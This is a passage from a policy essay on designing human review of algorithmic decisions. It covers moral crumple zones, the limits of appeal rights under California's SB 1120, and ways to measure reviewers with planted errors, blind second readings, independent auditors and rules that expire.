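Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

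The demand for evidence is good, and few existing review rules would meet it. But the test would apply only when an agency wants to introduce an algorithm, not when it wants to keep relying on people. A court could keep judges who do worse than a points table without justifying that choice, but would need a study and a vote to adopt the table. Seeking public approval can also attract spending by groups with a stake in the result, as California's vote on cash bail did. It would be fairer to ask for the same evidence about both methods.

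Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents involving automated systems, was more concerned about the reviewers. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes human operators who protect the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. For example, software flies a modern airliner most of the time, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for the flight (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016).

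One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft because they suddenly had to fly it without understanding its condition. They deserve some of the blame for their serious mistakes, but the system had handed them control at a very bad moment. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and aviation is very safe overall. Still, anyone whose job is to watch a system that seldom fails clearly faces the same danger.

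The judges discussed earlier seemed to use an algorithm's recommendation to shield themselves from blame. Elish describes the reverse, in which an organisation uses a person to shield its system. An insurer might find it cheaper to pay a reviewer and let her take the blame than to improve its software. The reviewer will then protect herself if she can, so if her manager notices every needless approval but never hears about wrong refusals, she has a reason to let the software's refusals stand.

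### What average accuracy leaves out

There can be good reasons for human review even if it doesn't reduce the average number of errors. For example, a system that is accurate overall may still make a few disastrous mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a hospital that trained several models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating patients with asthma as outpatients, which could have killed them. Asthmatics in the records had died less often than other patients, but only because doctors considered them especially vulnerable and automatically gave them extra care.

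Almost any doctor would notice this mistake, which is a strong argument for having doctors examine such a model but a weaker one for having them review every patient. The hospital found the problem while testing the model, before using it on new patients, and could correct it once for everyone. A busy reviewer who sees one asthmatic among many patients might miss it.

Medical knowledge can also change before anyone updates an algorithm, as Oakland Privacy told the committee. Suppose a new treatment makes some of the insurer's criteria obsolete, and the share of wrong refusals rises from 5% to 15%. The doctor could now wrongly overturn up to 7% of the correct refusals without adding errors overall, so at 3% her review would reduce errors. But the insurer could detect the software's decline without having her review everything. Careful checks of 400 random refusals would find about 20 wrong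 ones before the change and about 60 after it. Full review could then begin and continue until somebody fixed the software.

A right to contest a decision lets the person affected supply facts that the software and a reviewer may both lack. Harris might know that the prison log has confused him with another man, or that a job offer has come through since the interview. The right also directs reviewers to cases where someone thinks there is a mistake, which is more efficient than reviewing every case. Article 22 includes this right for decisions that rest on a contract or consent.

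However, a right to request review helps only the people who use it. Citing Kaiser Family Foundation data, Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, said that American insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of the refusals (West Hawaii Today, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). At that rate, the insurer's 10,000 refusals would produce at most 20 appeals. Even if every appeal were against a wrong refusal and succeeded, at least 480 of the 500 wrong refusals would stand. Many of the real refusals were presumably correct, or involved too little money to argue about. But seriously ill patients may lack the energy to appeal, and automatic review would help them much more than a right to request it.

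The remaining reason for requiring human review is that somebody should answer for a decision that changes a person's life. This reason rests on values, and SB 1120 serves it fairly well by giving the treating doctor the name and telephone number of a person to contact. But that person needs enough time to study the case and enough authority to change the decision. Without both, she is close to being one of Elish's crumple zones. An executive who chose the software and can withdraw it should answer for its general performance, since no reviewer of individual cases can do that.

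A legislature that wants human review for these reasons should state them. If it promises fewer errors instead, opponents can defeat the rule by showing that errors rose, even though having a person accountable for each decision may have been worth the extra errors.

### Designing a better review

A state that wants human review can also try to improve reviewers and weaken the interests that distort their decisions. The first step is to measure what reviewers do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A state could use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but it would need an experiment to estimate d and f.

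One way to estimate d is to plant errors. The insurer, or preferably somebody independent, mixes 100 refusals known to be wrong with the real ones and counts how many the doctor reverses. If she reverses 40, her true rate is probably between about 30% and 50%. Planting 100 clearly correct refusals gives an estimate of f, but one too rough to tell 3% from 2%. Somebody must remove the planted cases before they affect a patient. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions, shows that the method can measure automation bias. It didn't test whether planted errors make reviewers more alert, and nobody seems to have run a trial of that in courts or insurance.

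Real overrides can also be scored by checking later whether each one was right. The score has to measure results rather than agreement with the algorithm, because Almog's freelancers did worse when the person judging them could see how often they followed the AI. His experiment, which used blurred photographs, is the best test so far of this part of the design. No one seems to have tried letting professionals override only while their scores stay good. Such a scheme would be slow, because a doctor who reviewed 1,000 of the insurer's refusals would reverse only about 48 of them, and outcomes would be missing for many of the rest.

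In a blind second reading, another expert judges the case without knowing what the algorithm or the first reviewer decided. This prevents automation bias and keeps one colleague from protecting another. The ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read mammograms before seeing the AI's result, tested part of this idea with good results. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is similar only if the system's answer influences neither person, which is hard to ensure when their task is to confirm it.

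Suppose 5% of matches are false, and each of two checkers independently rejects 40% of the false matches and 3% of the true ones. If both must confirm a match, they reject 64% of the false matches and about 6% of the true ones. The share of cases in which the police act on a false match falls from 5% to 1.8%, but the total number of errors rises. That would be worthwhile if a false match meant a wrongful arrest and a rejected true match only meant looking again.

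Reviewers' pay also matters. A fee per case gives them a reason to hurry and their profession a reason to lobby for more reviews. A fee per refusal is worse, because it gives them a reason to refuse. A salary that doesn't depend on how many cases they review or what they decide removes these incentives, though they would still want to keep their jobs. The trial of trainee paediatricians is good evidence that fees affect how much work professionals find to do, but it didn't test the accuracy of people who review algorithms.

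Outside auditors can check both the algorithm and the reviewers, but an auditor whom the insurer chooses and pays has an interest in pleasing it. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors became more truthful when the researchers assigned them to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The plants then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a medical decision, but a state could appoint auditors of insurance software in the same way.

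Finally, a review rule could expire unless evidence shows that it works. California might require a doctor to review every refusal for three years, use planted errors and blind readings to estimate d and f, and then keep the rule only for the kinds of cases in which review had prevented more harm than it caused. Permission to use software without review should expire in the same way. The right to contest a decision should stay whatever the results, because the case for it doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate than the software.

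No state seems to have tested an expiry date of this kind. Utah's prescription pilot comes closest, but its stages aren't tied to set results. An expiry date gives people a new reason to influence the measurements. An insurer that wanted to stop paying reviewers might collect the data badly and then argue that nobody had shown that review helps. When results are missing, the review rule should therefore continue if the insurer holds the records, but it would be safer to let the rule lapse if a doctors' association holds them.
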